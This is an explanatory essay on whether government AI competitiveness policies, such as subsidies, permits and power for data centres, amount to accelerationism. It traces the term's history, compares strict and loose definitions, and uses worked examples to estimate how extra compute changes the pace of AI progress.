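# Does speeding up AI deployment for competitiveness amount to accelerationism?

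## What accelerationism means, and how to tell whether a policy speeds AI up

In debates about artificial intelligence, accelerationism is the view that AI development should go faster than it otherwise would, with few or no restraints. Competitiveness policy is government action to make a country's AI industry stronger than its rivals', such as helping companies that build data centres and power plants, promoting chip and model exports, and buying AI for the military. Many people who support these measures do not consider themselves accelerationists, though some of their critics see them that way. In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) described accelerationism as an article of faith among leaders of the AI industry and the Trump administration, and called their warnings about a race with China a self-serving con. Hyams, a former chief executive of the jobs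 site Indeed, has his own political stake as a board member of Guardrails Alliance, a campaign fund that supports restrictions on AI.

The disagreement is partly about whether the policies make AI improve faster and partly about "accelerationism," a word whose meaning has changed several times in fifty years.

### From philosophy to the White House

In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or push its movement further. They favoured pushing it further, and borrowed Nietzsche's phrase "accelerate the process" to describe this. In his 2017 essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, the British philosopher Nick Land found the same idea in an 1848 speech by Karl Marx, who supported free trade because he thought it would hasten social revolution.

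Land argues that capitalism runs on positive feedback, unlike a thermostat, which uses negative feedback to hold a room at one temperature. Commerce stimulates industry, industry stimulates commerce, and the cycle keeps speeding up with no purpose beyond its own growth. Land describes humanity as capitalism's "temporary host, not its master". This is hardly a programme for governments, since Land expects the process to move too fast for anyone to steer.

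The name came from an opponent, the critic Benjamin Noys, in 2010. Three years later Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a manifesto for a left-wing version that would keep the technological acceleration and discard the capitalism, a separation that Land dismissed as artificial. By November 2025 Noys, writing in e-flux (2025), was considering whether accelerationism had disappeared or mutated. (Far-right extremists also use the word, for a strategy of hastening social collapse through violence. That usage has no part in the dispute about AI.)

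The Silicon Valley movement began in May 2022, when a Twitter user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. The name plays on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many members who fear that AI could cause human extinction. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* quotes one of the first replies, in which the political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism was "unfortunately now just a buzzword". Forbes later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

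*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published in the Jezos newsletter in July 2022, sets out the movement's reasoning. It starts from the claim that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture and dissipate more energy, and it treats life, intelligence and markets as forms of that tendency. It then argues against heavy regulation by analogy with the geneticist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. On this analogy, heavy regulation reduces the variety of things that firms try, so a civilisation adapts more slowly. The notes conclude that people should help the process along and leave markets free to experiment.

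Both steps are open to challenge. An outcome that physics favours need not be good. A reader made this point in a comment on the post, with a story about a doctor who leaves a cancer untreated because decay, too, is the will of the universe. The appeal to Fisher assumes that a population survives its failed experiments, which people who fear an AI catastrophe doubt.

The physics mattered less as the movement grew. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Hyams quotes its definition of accelerationism: "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". According to *A guide to the AI tribes*, fewer people now call themselves e/acc than at the movement's peak in 2024, but its spirit passed into a "Tech Right" around the Trump White House, with Andreessen and David Sacks, the president's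 AI adviser at the time, as its leading figures. (The guide's author works at a journalism centre that takes money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work.)

Current definitions usually combine speed with freedom from restraint. Chinasa Okolo's editorial in the journal *Science*, *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (2025), defines AI accelerationism as the idea that AI development should accelerate "without restraint" to drive radical social change. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* describes accelerationists as wanting to expand AI's capabilities as quickly as possible, free of safety concerns and government meddling. Journalists often apply the label to people just for opposing restraints. For example, Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, wrote of accelerationists in the White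 House after Sacks accused the AI company Anthropic of spreading fear to win favourable regulation. That accusation was about regulation and did not address how fast AI should improve.

### Belief, intention and effect

Calling a policy accelerationist may be a claim about belief (its backers think faster AI is better), intention (they mean the policy to speed AI up) or effect (the policy does speed AI up).

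*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Matthew Barnett, 2026) states the belief carefully. Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work with AI, and so has a commercial interest in the answer. The essay's case rests on people alive today, who would gain from faster medical progress and greater prosperity. Its support for acceleration is conditional. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points, but would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die of disease and ageing in the meantime. The safety gained per year of delay is a hundred times greater in the first case than in the second, and the disagreement with safety advocates is largely about where the true figure lies between the two. Barnett puts it near the lower end, arguing that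 aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safe through widespread use and not through pauses. Someone who thinks engineers cannot learn from an AI disaster as they do from a plane crash will put it higher.

Someone can intend to speed up AI without holding this belief. An official might wish that every country would slow down and still try to speed up AI at home. Their reason would be the race argument, that a country must not slow its AI development because a rival would take the lead.

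A policy can speed AI up even if its maker has no such aim. Suppose a governor with no opinion about AI builds a power line to lower household electricity bills. Two years later, an AI company uses half of the new supply to run a training centre it could not otherwise have run, and releases its next model a little sooner. Private acts can have the same effect. *A guide to the AI tribes* recounts that in 2010 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was already worried about AI safety and now wants AI development to stop, introduced two founders of DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel. Within weeks, Thiel gave the company its first major investment.

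Actual policy proposals are often harder to classify. In *An AI Agenda for a New Era*, a 2025 memo for the centrist think tank Third Way, Mike Sexton urges Democrats to give up their hostility to technology. Sexton does not express the accelerationist belief: he calls e/acc "fringe", treats it and AI "doomerism" as opposite errors, and warns against rejecting all regulation. The memo nevertheless recommends easier permits for power plants that supply data centres, federal land for data centres, more research funding, visas for foreign AI specialists, an aggressive export strategy and new AI weaponry. Sexton also wants policymakers to "advance the state-of-the-art in AI" and calls regulation that aims to slow development "a fool's errand", which shows at least a partial intention to make AI better sooner. Whether the recommendations would do so depends on how each one affects the companies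 that build new models.

### Deployment, capability development and compute

Capability development is the research and training that produce more capable models. In training, a computer adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. Alongside each large training run, researchers run many smaller experiments to find better methods. Deployment is the use of existing models, for example by a hospital to draft discharge letters, a bank to check transactions, or an army to sort satellite images. In principle, a country could double its deployment without the models improving.

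Both activities need compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Research compute is used to make better models, while customer compute runs models for users. Many chips can do either job, and their owners can switch them between the two. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the size of a new data centre alone how much it will contribute to the next generation of models.

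Deployment can contribute to capability development in other ways too. Sales of existing models bring in money that a company can spend on research. Wide use exposes faults, which according to Barnett is how a technology becomes safer, but a model with fewer faults is also a more capable product. Engineers at an AI company may also use the current model to help write the training software for the next one, which is both deployment and capability development.

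It also matters which capabilities a policy promotes. Guy Raveh, commenting on Barnett's essay, suggested speeding up specialised scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing the language models behind chatbots. Barnett replied that general-purpose agents would do far more for health, because a medical discovery is useful only once other industries can manufacture and deliver it. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, which needed, among other things, plants that could liquefy helium on a large scale. Barnett thinks the features that make general agents useful also make them risky, so removing the danger means losing some of the benefit. If Raveh is right, a government could promote beneficial tools without also promoting frontier models, the most capable of their time. A general subsidy for data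 centres would not do this, because the operator and its tenants decide what runs there.

### Four questions to ask of any policy

To judge whether a policy speeds AI up, we need to know what its backers say it is for, how it could speed up capability development, how much of that development would have happened without it, and what offsets its effect.

An invented case shows how the answers fit together. A state waives its 6 per cent sales tax on equipment for a new data centre. Data centres are usually measured by the power they draw, and this one will draw 100 megawatts. It will cost $4 billion, including $3 billion for equipment, so the waiver is worth $180 million, or 4.5 per cent of the total cost. The tenant, an AI company, plans to use 30 megawatts for research and 70 for customers.

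The governor's stated aim for the waiver is to bring construction jobs and property-tax revenue. Unless something in the record contradicts this, it is good evidence of the governor's intention. It is not evidence of the waiver's effect.

The 30 megawatts of research compute contribute directly to developing more capable models. The 70 megawatts for customers are deployment, and they contribute mainly through the revenue they earn.

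Whether a policy speeds AI up depends on the baseline, the pace AI would have had without the policy. Nobody can observe a baseline, and people disagree about which one to choose, but an analyst can list the possibilities and give each a rough probability.

| Without the waiver, the company would have built | Assumed probability | Time gained by the waiver |
|---|---|---|
| on the same site, on the same date | 50% | none |
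| in a neighbouring state, on the same date | 30% | none |
| in a neighbouring state, nine months later | 20% | nine months |

The expected gain is 30 megawatts × 9 months × 20 per cent, or 54 megawatt-months of research compute (a megawatt-month is one megawatt of capacity in use for one month). A press release advertising 100 megawatts for ten years would be referring to 12,000 megawatt-months. Counting only the effect on timing, the policy adds less than half of one per cent of that. This result depends on guesses. If the chance of a nine-month delay were 80 per cent instead of 20, the gain would be four times as large.

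If the company would have built on the same site anyway, the waiver just leaves it $180 million richer. At the same cost per megawatt, that money could still pay for another 4.5 megawatts, if the company chose to spend it that way and could find the chips and the power.

The middle row of the table matters for competitiveness policy in general. A governor sees a data centre that goes to a neighbouring state as a total loss, even though the change of location doesn't affect the pace of AI. The same can be true between countries. A subsidy that moves a data centre from the Persian Gulf to Texas strengthens the American industry but may not speed up AI development worldwide.

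**Offsets.** A measure counts as an offset here only if it slows capability development. If the state required the tenant to reserve a tenth of its research compute for safety testing, that would take 3 of the 30 megawatts away from work on new capabilities, unless the testing itself led to better models. If the site's demand for electricity delays another AI data centre on the same grid, that delay is also an offset. A requirement to recycle cooling water is not an offset, because it protects the local river without slowing development. Several of the protections that Sexton proposes could also prevent a good deal of harm without delaying the next model, including criminal penalties for AI-generated child sexual abuse material, a right to contest biased decisions by AI, and the reversal of job cuts at the federal cybersecurity agency.

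### The strict and the loose definition

Under the strict definition, an accelerationist wants AI to progress faster than it does now. Another commenter on Barnett's essay, titotal, used this definition and asked how fast Barnett thought AI progress should be, and what changes would achieve that speed. The question is fair because Barnett spends much of the essay arguing against delay, and a reader could fully accept that argument and still be content with the present pace. That reader would be an accelerationist only under the loose definition, which includes anyone who opposes restraints on AI.

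Someone who wants AI to advance quickly can also support restraining it. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Venkatesh Rao (2026) defends pacing under the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities improve without stopping development.

Under the strict definition, whether competitiveness policy amounts to accelerationism depends on what its backers want. The governor in the power line example is not an accelerationist, even though the line sped up AI. An official who funds data centres to make the next generation of models arrive sooner is an accelerationist, even if companies would have built all the same data centres without the money.

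Under the loose definition, a policy is accelerationist if it relaxes the rules on AI, whether or not it speeds AI up. A legislature that repealed a safety law for children's chatbots would therefore count as accelerationist, even if no company trained its next model any sooner. A government that paid for enormous data centres but also required a licence for every large training run would not, however much the new compute sped up research.

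## The claim to be neither slowing AI down nor speeding it up

Many supporters of competitiveness policy say they are neither slowing AI down nor speeding it up, though few use exactly those words. Politicians, companies and think tanks make versions of this claim when they support building more AI along with some rules for it. Most of these statements date from 2026.

On 1 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called for a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism" (roughly, boundless enthusiasm for AI and the expectation of catastrophe), according to Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). On 12 October, Narayan told an audience in London "I won't promise that we can stop change", but promised that working people would not bear its cost (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*,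 2026). Later that month, Narayan warned that technology tycoons must not "let rip" with AI. Hughes and Lloyd (2026) reported in *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* that John Healey was then preparing a Budget that would boost investment in AI.

*Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the Democratic US senator wants to race China and also to regulate frontier models like nuclear weapons and aeroplanes. Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, hoped for light-touch regulation "without sacrificing AI innovation". Walker (2026), writing for Google in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, rejected the "false choice between over-regulation and no regulation" and proposed voluntary audits that would keep people safe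 "without impacting progress". OpenAI's *AI policy window* asked for frontier rules that would not end up "driving innovation overseas". The middle position suits Google and OpenAI commercially, since both want more power and chips and would have to pay to comply with strict rules.

Some leaders make no such claim. AEI's *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient* (2025), from the newsletter Faster, Please!, quotes President Trump's July 2025 promise to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence" and describes his AI Action Plan as "geostrategic competitiveness policy". In Tech Policy Press' *The Age of AI Anxiety and the Hope of Democratic Resistance*, a critic wrote that the same plan reinforced an "accelerationist trajectory". Trump's promise fits either description, because a country can lead by speeding up or by holding its rivals back.

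People who say they are neither slowing AI down nor speeding it up may mean that their policies don't change its pace, that its direction matters more than its speed, or that safety and progress don't conflict.

### An unchanged pace

Taken literally, the claim is that AI would improve at the same rate with or without the policy. In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, Leicht, who writes on AI policy, gives a reason this might be roughly true. A homeostatic system corrects itself, as a body does when it sweats in the heat. Leicht expects AI progress to do the same, because the faster companies develop and deploy AI, the more friction they create, which slows them down.

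Some of the friction arises inside the companies, though Leicht considers this the weakest effect. A laboratory that suddenly has hundreds of millions of customers must hire people for marketing, legal work and reliability, and may lose the culture that produced its discoveries. A company that needs more chips to serve customers must also take some from research, because power stations and chip factories take years to build. If an AI agent becomes able to work coherently for twice as long, and people use it twice as often, it needs about four times the compute. The last effect is political. Weavers rioted when machines suddenly replaced them, whereas farm work disappeared slowly enough for people to move to the cities and find other jobs. Leicht expects rapid automation by AI to provoke a backlash like the weavers', and governments to respond with restrictions.

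These forces would weaken the effect of a policy that promotes AI, but probably not cancel it. The compute trade-off applies only while compute is scarce, and competitiveness policy aims to make it less scarce. Leicht also accepts that companies must deploy AI widely to keep investors paying for research. Leicht names AI-assisted research as a possible way around the friction, but doubts that it would matter much. That doubt is now harder to defend. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) reports that, according to engineers at some frontier laboratories, current AI systems write a significant majority of the code for the next ones.

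### The baseline problem

An official can describe the same policy, with equal honesty, as keeping AI's pace or as raising it. Suppose that the compute available for AI research already doubles every six months. (The figure is hypothetical.) A year from now, the queue for grid connections will grow so long that compute will double only every twelve months unless the government clears it. With 100 units of compute today, the two futures look like this:

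| Months from now | Compute if the government clears the queue | Compute if the queue remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 | 400 | 400 |
| 24 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 36 | 6,400 | 1,600 |

An official who compares the middle column with the past sees no acceleration, because compute doubled every six months before the policy and still does. But compared with the right-hand column, research compute under the policy is twice as high after two years and four times as high after three, and it reaches 1,600 units a year earlier.

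The baseline in the right-hand column is based on a guess, because companies stuck in the queue might install their own gas turbines. If there is a 50% chance that they would have kept up the six-month doubling this way, the expected figure without the policy is 1,200 units after two years, and the policy adds a third to the total instead of doubling it. Doubling the compute also doesn't make a model twice as capable.

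Officials who point to the trend may also treat it as inevitable. *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, by the AI Now Institute, which criticises the power of large technology companies, objected to talk that makes AI's current trajectory "appear inevitable". In the example, the trend continues only because the government clears the queue.

People's politics also affect which baseline seems normal to them, even if they agree on every number in the table. In January 2025 Trump signed an order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", that called for fewer regulatory burdens on AI, as the Atlantic Council noted. A libertarian who regards those burdens as interference would see their removal as a return to AI's natural pace. Someone who thinks the rules were reasonable would see it as speeding AI up. A supporter of a moratorium might accuse a government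 that does nothing of speeding AI up, because AI would advance more slowly under a moratorium.

### Direction before speed

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a pro-technology think tank, argued before the 2024 election that "accelerate vs. decelerate" is a false dichotomy. In Hammond's view, innovation is more like a search down branching paths than faster or slower movement along a single line. If advanced AI is a test that civilisations can fail, survival probably depends more on which paths people take than on how fast they go. Someone can want faster progress in housing, transport and medicine and still worry about AI. People could also use advanced AI to cure diseases without building a unified superintelligence, a single system far beyond human abilities. Hammond wanted the government to monitor the frontier laboratories closely while deregulating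 most other sectors.

Hammond made an exception for cases where speed leaves society too little time to change paths, and that exception may cover a good deal. In the summer of 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that by January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model whose base model had apparently cost less than $6 million in its final training run, not counting earlier experiments. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the bill, but if he had signed it, its threshold would have been largely obsolete within months, and changing it would have required another bill. If AI had advanced at half the speed, legislators would have had about twice as long to notice and respond.

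Several British statements agree with Hammond on this question. In *Acceleration is not a strategy*, the think tank IPPR urged European governments to "deliberately steer this transformation towards public value" and complained that policy had so far been too timid. Narayan wants machines that help scientists discover medicines and give care workers more time with the people they look after.

To steer AI, a government has to favour some kinds over others. It could reserve a public computer for medical research, or pay for tools that help defenders more than attackers. The second is the idea behind "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, a philosophy that the cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin proposed. A general subsidy for data centres doesn't favour one kind of AI over another.

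Steering AI can also affect its speed. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), an essay that argues for considering a slowdown, counts shifting people and money from risky AI projects to safer ones as a way of slowing dangerous AI. But if a government supports the safer projects with new money and new chips, the risky ones may lose nothing.

### Safety at no cost in speed

Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, deny that making AI safer necessarily means slowing it down. They argue for "radical optionality", which means that governments should avoid overregulating AI now while spending almost any amount of money on their ability to regulate it well later. Nobody knows what the risks will be, and a competent agency takes years to build. Winter and Bullock think there is a real possibility that AI will change society as much as the Industrial Revolution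 did, possibly within ten years. They argue that, given those stakes, even a measure with a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing could be worth its cost to taxpayers.

They propose measures that would require little of AI companies. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed but never completed would have required about five companies to each email the government roughly once every few months about matters such as safety tests and the security of their models. Laws in California and New York require companies to publish safety plans much like those they were already writing voluntarily. Whistleblower protection requires almost nothing of a company except not punishing employees who report serious dangers, although the company might face a few more frivolous lawsuits.

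Winter and Bullock also want governments to share test results with close allies, and want companies to be free to exchange safety information without breaking antitrust law. They would let a regulator define "frontier model" and update the definition, which would avoid the problem with SB 1047. They favour more testing by government and independent groups. They admit that outside audits would cost companies somewhat more, but still fairly little.

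The argument is convincing for most of these measures, since sending an email every few months will not delay a training run. But Winter and Bullock chose them because they impose little burden, and the argument does not extend to stricter rules. A company that needs a licence to train a model, for example, will sometimes have to wait for one. Grace thought that requiring safety before specific developments "implies slower progress".

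Radical optionality could also affect the pace of AI development later. An option to regulate is worth developing only if a government might use it. The flexible rules that Winter and Bullock recommend include if-then commitments, which take effect only when a specified trigger occurs, and some of these might well slow development. But they also warn that an unprepared government could panic and regulate harshly. Suppose an unprepared government has a 10 per cent chance of freezing AI development for a year, and a prepared one has a 20 per cent chance of freezing it for three months. The expected delay is 1.2 months without preparation and 0.6 months with it. On these invented figures, preparing to regulate would speed up AI development on average by halving the expected delay.

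Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar with posts at Cato and the Abundance Institute, makes a related case for checks before release. He was responding to tests in which Britain's AI Security Institute found that unsophisticated attackers could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI for extensive cyberattacks. Both companies withheld general access to such tools. In *The End of the AI Binary*, Frazier (2026) wrote that the contest between accelerationists and doomers "was always a false choice". He added that the government could not make such checks mandatory unless Congress passed a law, and he wanted any such law to include an expiry date. He denied that such safeguards are "a brake on progress", arguing that the public will turn against AI if officials ignore the dangers.

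A check before release delays deployment, but the company can keep using the model for its own research in the meantime. If Frazier is also right about the backlash, the check makes AI advance faster in the long run than it would without one. That gives accelerationists a reason to support the check, but it does not make the policy neutral.

These arguments are all about safeguards. They may show that a government is not slowing AI down, but they cannot show whether it is speeding AI up by approving data centres and power lines at the same time.

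### Whether any policy can be neutral

The Internet Governance Project, an academic group, argued in *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) that governments and companies are trying to believe two incompatible stories: that AI might escape human control, so countries should slow down together, and that AI is a race with China, so each country should move as fast as it can. The group's main example is Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which attributed American innovation to the absence of burdensome regulation and then asked companies to let security agencies examine frontier models before release.

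A government can coherently combine policies that speed AI up with policies that slow it down. For example, cheap electricity could bring the next model forward by three months while a licensing requirement delays it by three months, leaving the pace unchanged. But to claim neutrality on that ground, the government would need to estimate both effects.

A stronger objection is that a government changes AI's pace whenever it changes the supply of compute, money or skilled people, whatever it says about its aims. Hyams does not state this as a general principle, but comes close when comparing AI with nuclear weapons. When the Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949, Hyams writes, the United States did not offer companies "massive financial incentives" to build their own reactors and weapons as quickly as possible, or remove all regulation so that they could innovate faster. Instead, Hyams says, it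 led an international collaboration. Hyams sees incentives and deregulation as acceleration, and the race with China as the excuse for it, but leaves out that the United States also built tens of thousands of warheads during the Cold War.

Hyams is suspicious of the excuse because the loudest supporters of acceleration have direct financial ties to AI's growth, and because the administration that warns about China also reopened sales of advanced chips to it. A writer in UnHerd (2025) had already predicted that accelerationists would increasingly present regulation as surrender to China.

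The argument about China also bears on the baseline. Sexton reports broad recognition in Washington that China would readily "fill the void" if the United States slowed down. In that case, American restraint might change who leads without much affecting the pace of AI worldwide. Hyams replies that Chinese companies own only an estimated 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and that much of their progress comes from distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones probably would too. If Hyams is right, American policy also sets the pace of AI in much of the world, so any push it gives American companies matters more.

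The evidence for Hyams's account is mixed. According to the Internet Governance Project, executives at Anthropic and OpenAI also warned officials that Chinese companies were catching up through distillation. This supports Hyams's account of how those companies advance, though Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in restricting them. The group also notes that in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the largest model whose weights anyone can download, which suggests that more can be done with 5 per cent of the world's compute than Hyams implies.

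Defenders of competitiveness policy can reply that if changing the supply of an input is enough, every roads or energy bill is accelerationist. Roads carry lorries to chip factories, and power stations supply data centres along with everyone else. Some policies with other aims do affect AI quite directly. Liccardo, in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, proposed to relieve the pressure that data centres put on electricity rates by offering AI companies "what they want most: speed". (Liccardo is a Democratic congressman who represents part of Silicon Valley.)

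Two hypothetical energy bills show how far the reply succeeds. The first adds 10,000 megawatts of generating capacity for all customers. Data centres run by AI companies take a tenth of it and use 30 per cent of their share, or 300 megawatts, for research. The second adds only 1,000 megawatts, all reserved for AI data centres, which also use 30 per cent, or 300 megawatts, for research. If the companies could not have found the power elsewhere, both bills speed AI up by the same amount.

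The critics are therefore right that the general bill is not neutral. But its sponsors may be no more accelerationist than the governor who built a power line to lower household electricity costs. The second bill does raise a question about its sponsors' intentions, because they chose AI companies as the beneficiaries.

Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, recalled in December 2022 that among people who feared human extinction from AI, not actively speeding it up had been "popular", but they had tended to dismiss or ignore the idea of actively slowing it down. They worried that the most careful companies and countries would slow down first and lose to reckless ones. Worldwide coordination seemed hopeless, and some did not want to antagonise friends who worked at AI companies. Slowing AI down would also have required persuading or compelling other people, whereas a person could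 avoid speeding it up just by choosing a different job or cause.

Grace thought this contrast was exaggerated, because societies often hold back valuable technologies. The American drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Fear of human cloning has kept almost every country from pursuing it, without an explicit agreement. The vaccine example supports Grace's claim that restraint is common, but it also shows that restraint can do serious harm.

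By September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development. *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (Digital Journal, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the call, as did Elon Musk. Trump rejected it within days, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

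Grace's list of ways to slow AI down begins with not devoting one's life or millions of dollars to advancing AI, and extends to much harder measures such as regulating the production and trade of computer chips. A government that subsidises data centres for frontier research is not doing even the first of these, though its ministers may sincerely say that they are not trying to speed AI up.

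## The American programme of data centres and electricity

Since July 2025 the American government has been trying to speed up the construction of data centres and the power stations that supply them. Its *AI Action Plan* (2025), titled *Winning the Race*, sets out how. One of its headings calls for a grid "to Match the Pace of AI Innovation". That wording implies that the pace is already set, although it might have dropped without new electricity supply. Whether the programme speeds up AI depends on what else holds AI companies back and what they do with the extra compute.

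### What the government has done

Most of the measures remove delays. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies must study a project's environmental effects before they approve or fund it, which can take years. The plan asks agencies to exempt data-centre work that normally has no significant effect. It would put more projects through FAST-41, which gives all the agencies involved a shared timetable. It also raises the idea of a nationwide permit for building on wetlands and streams, which developers could use without notifying the government first. It asks agencies that own a lot of land to look for sites for data centres and the power stations that would serve them.

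For electricity, the plan recommends keeping power stations from closing early, getting more out of existing power lines, and quickly connecting new plants that can run on demand. It also suggests that large customers cut their consumption when the grid is short of power, which would leave room to connect more of them. Other measures support chip factories and train electricians.

President Trump signed an order on data-centre permits the day the plan came out. It covers AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, and allows for loans, grants and tax incentives as well as faster reviews. It also revoked an order, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, that had offered federal land to AI developers but required them to bring clean power. The Energy Department then picked four of its own sites for data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. In October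 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, directed the federal energy regulator to consider national rules for connecting customers that draw more than 20 megawatts from the high-voltage grid.

The permit measures affect only some projects, because a company that builds on private land with its own money often needs no federal environmental review. It needs zoning approval from the county, a state air permit for its generators, and a connection from a utility. Federal permits matter most on federal land, on wetlands, and for long power lines.

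Two think tanks had proposed much of this in early 2025, when the government asked the public for suggestions. The Institute for Progress (IFP), which campaigns for faster innovation, wanted "Special Compute Zones" where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. (A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor.) A training cluster can go wherever there is power, so the government could choose places where building is easy, such as federal land or the sites of retired coal plants. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), where Samuel Hammond works, asked for the same zones in *Developing an AI Action Plan* (2025). Both groups wanted the president to use the Defense Production Act to obtain scarce equipment. This Cold War law lets the government move chosen buyers to the front of the queue. FAI also asked for national-security exemptions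 from the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act.

*Power Couple* (Gui and Dai, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, equivalent to a constant draw of about 47 gigawatts. One 5-gigawatt cluster running at full power would use more than a tenth of that.

IFP proposed that companies receiving federal help in its zones be required to protect their models against theft by foreign states. It argued that AI companies spend too little on security because they are racing each other, and a company that spent enough to keep out China's best hackers might fall behind. A rule that bound all of them would remove that disadvantage. The administration took up the land, the exemptions and the faster permits, but the plan doesn't make them conditional on protecting models. Its security rule for new data centres aims to keep out equipment from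 foreign adversaries. To protect the models themselves, the plan proposes only that agencies collaborate with the companies.

Private companies have announced very large projects. In September 2025 OpenAI and its partners Oracle and SoftBank said that their Stargate sites had reached nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity, at a cost of more than $400 billion over three years. A year later Anthropic disclosed plans of a similar size. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that the company also intends to set up its own data centres. These are plans and contracts, and the planned capacity can't be used for training until it has been built, connected and filled with chips.

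### From compute to capability

How much faster would AI improve if such a programme succeeded? Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a simple formula. Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and the paper is mainly about international agreements, but its formula works for any policy that changes the supply of compute:

pace of capability development = research productivity × (research compute)^ε

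The exponent ε (epsilon) describes how strongly the pace responds to research compute. Gan sets it at ½, so the pace grows with the square root of research compute, and a company needs four times the compute to double its pace. The returns diminish, as they would if researchers ran their most promising experiments first.

Research productivity is the progress that a company gets from a given amount of compute. It rises as models improve, because AI systems help with the research that produces better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement. Gan's scenario begins with a model that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field, and productivity rises tenfold in between. Compute also doubles every six months, so the compute term in the formula doubles every year if the company keeps giving research the same share.

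Suppose, for illustration, that an AI company uses 30 of its 100 units of compute for research and 70 to serve customers. A government programme then gives it 20 more units.

If the company divides its compute in the same proportions as before, research compute goes from 30 to 36 units, or 1.2 times as much. The square root of 1.2 is 1.095, so the pace rises by 9.5 per cent. If all the new compute serves customers, research still has 30 units and the pace doesn't change. If all the new compute goes to research, research has 50 units, or 1.67 times as much, and the pace rises by 29 per cent.

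A programme might instead bring forward capacity that companies would have built anyway. If everything arrives three months early, a company has, at any date, the compute it would otherwise have had three months later. If compute doubles every six months, that is 1.41 times as much, and the pace rises by 19 per cent. At the same doubling time, a permanent 20 per cent increase in compute equals about seven weeks of normal growth.

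These percentages compare the pace of research at the same date and the same level of capability. The actual difference grows over time, because faster research produces better models sooner, which speed up research further. In Gan's scenario, the whole period lasts 18 months at full speed. With 20 per cent more compute and unchanged shares, research at the end of the first year would run about 21 per cent faster than it otherwise would at that date. Roughly half of the gain would come from the extra compute and half from a better model.

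| What the programme does | Research compute at the start | Change in pace | Length of the 18-month stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 20%, all for customers | 30 | none | 18.0 months |
| Adds 20%, shares unchanged | 36 | +9.5% | 17.0 months |
| Brings all compute forward three months, shares unchanged | 42.4 | +19% | 16.1 months |
| Adds 20%, all for research | 50 | +29% | 15.3 months |

So having a fifth more compute throughout saves about a month if the company doesn't change its priorities. Whether that month matters depends on how dangerous one thinks the period is. In Gan's scenario, each month of safety research makes every later model about 8 per cent less dangerous, and a faster pace leaves less time for that research. Someone who expects little danger will instead see the benefit of getting medicines and other advances a month earlier.

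The formula is a rough guide. Gan assumed the value of ε rather than estimating it from data. If ε were 1, the 20 per cent increase with unchanged shares would raise the pace by 20 per cent, and if it were 0.3, by less than 6 per cent. The length of the stretch comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A new idea that makes training cheaper could also matter more than building more data centres, and the formula can represent that only as a jump in productivity.

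### How companies divide their compute

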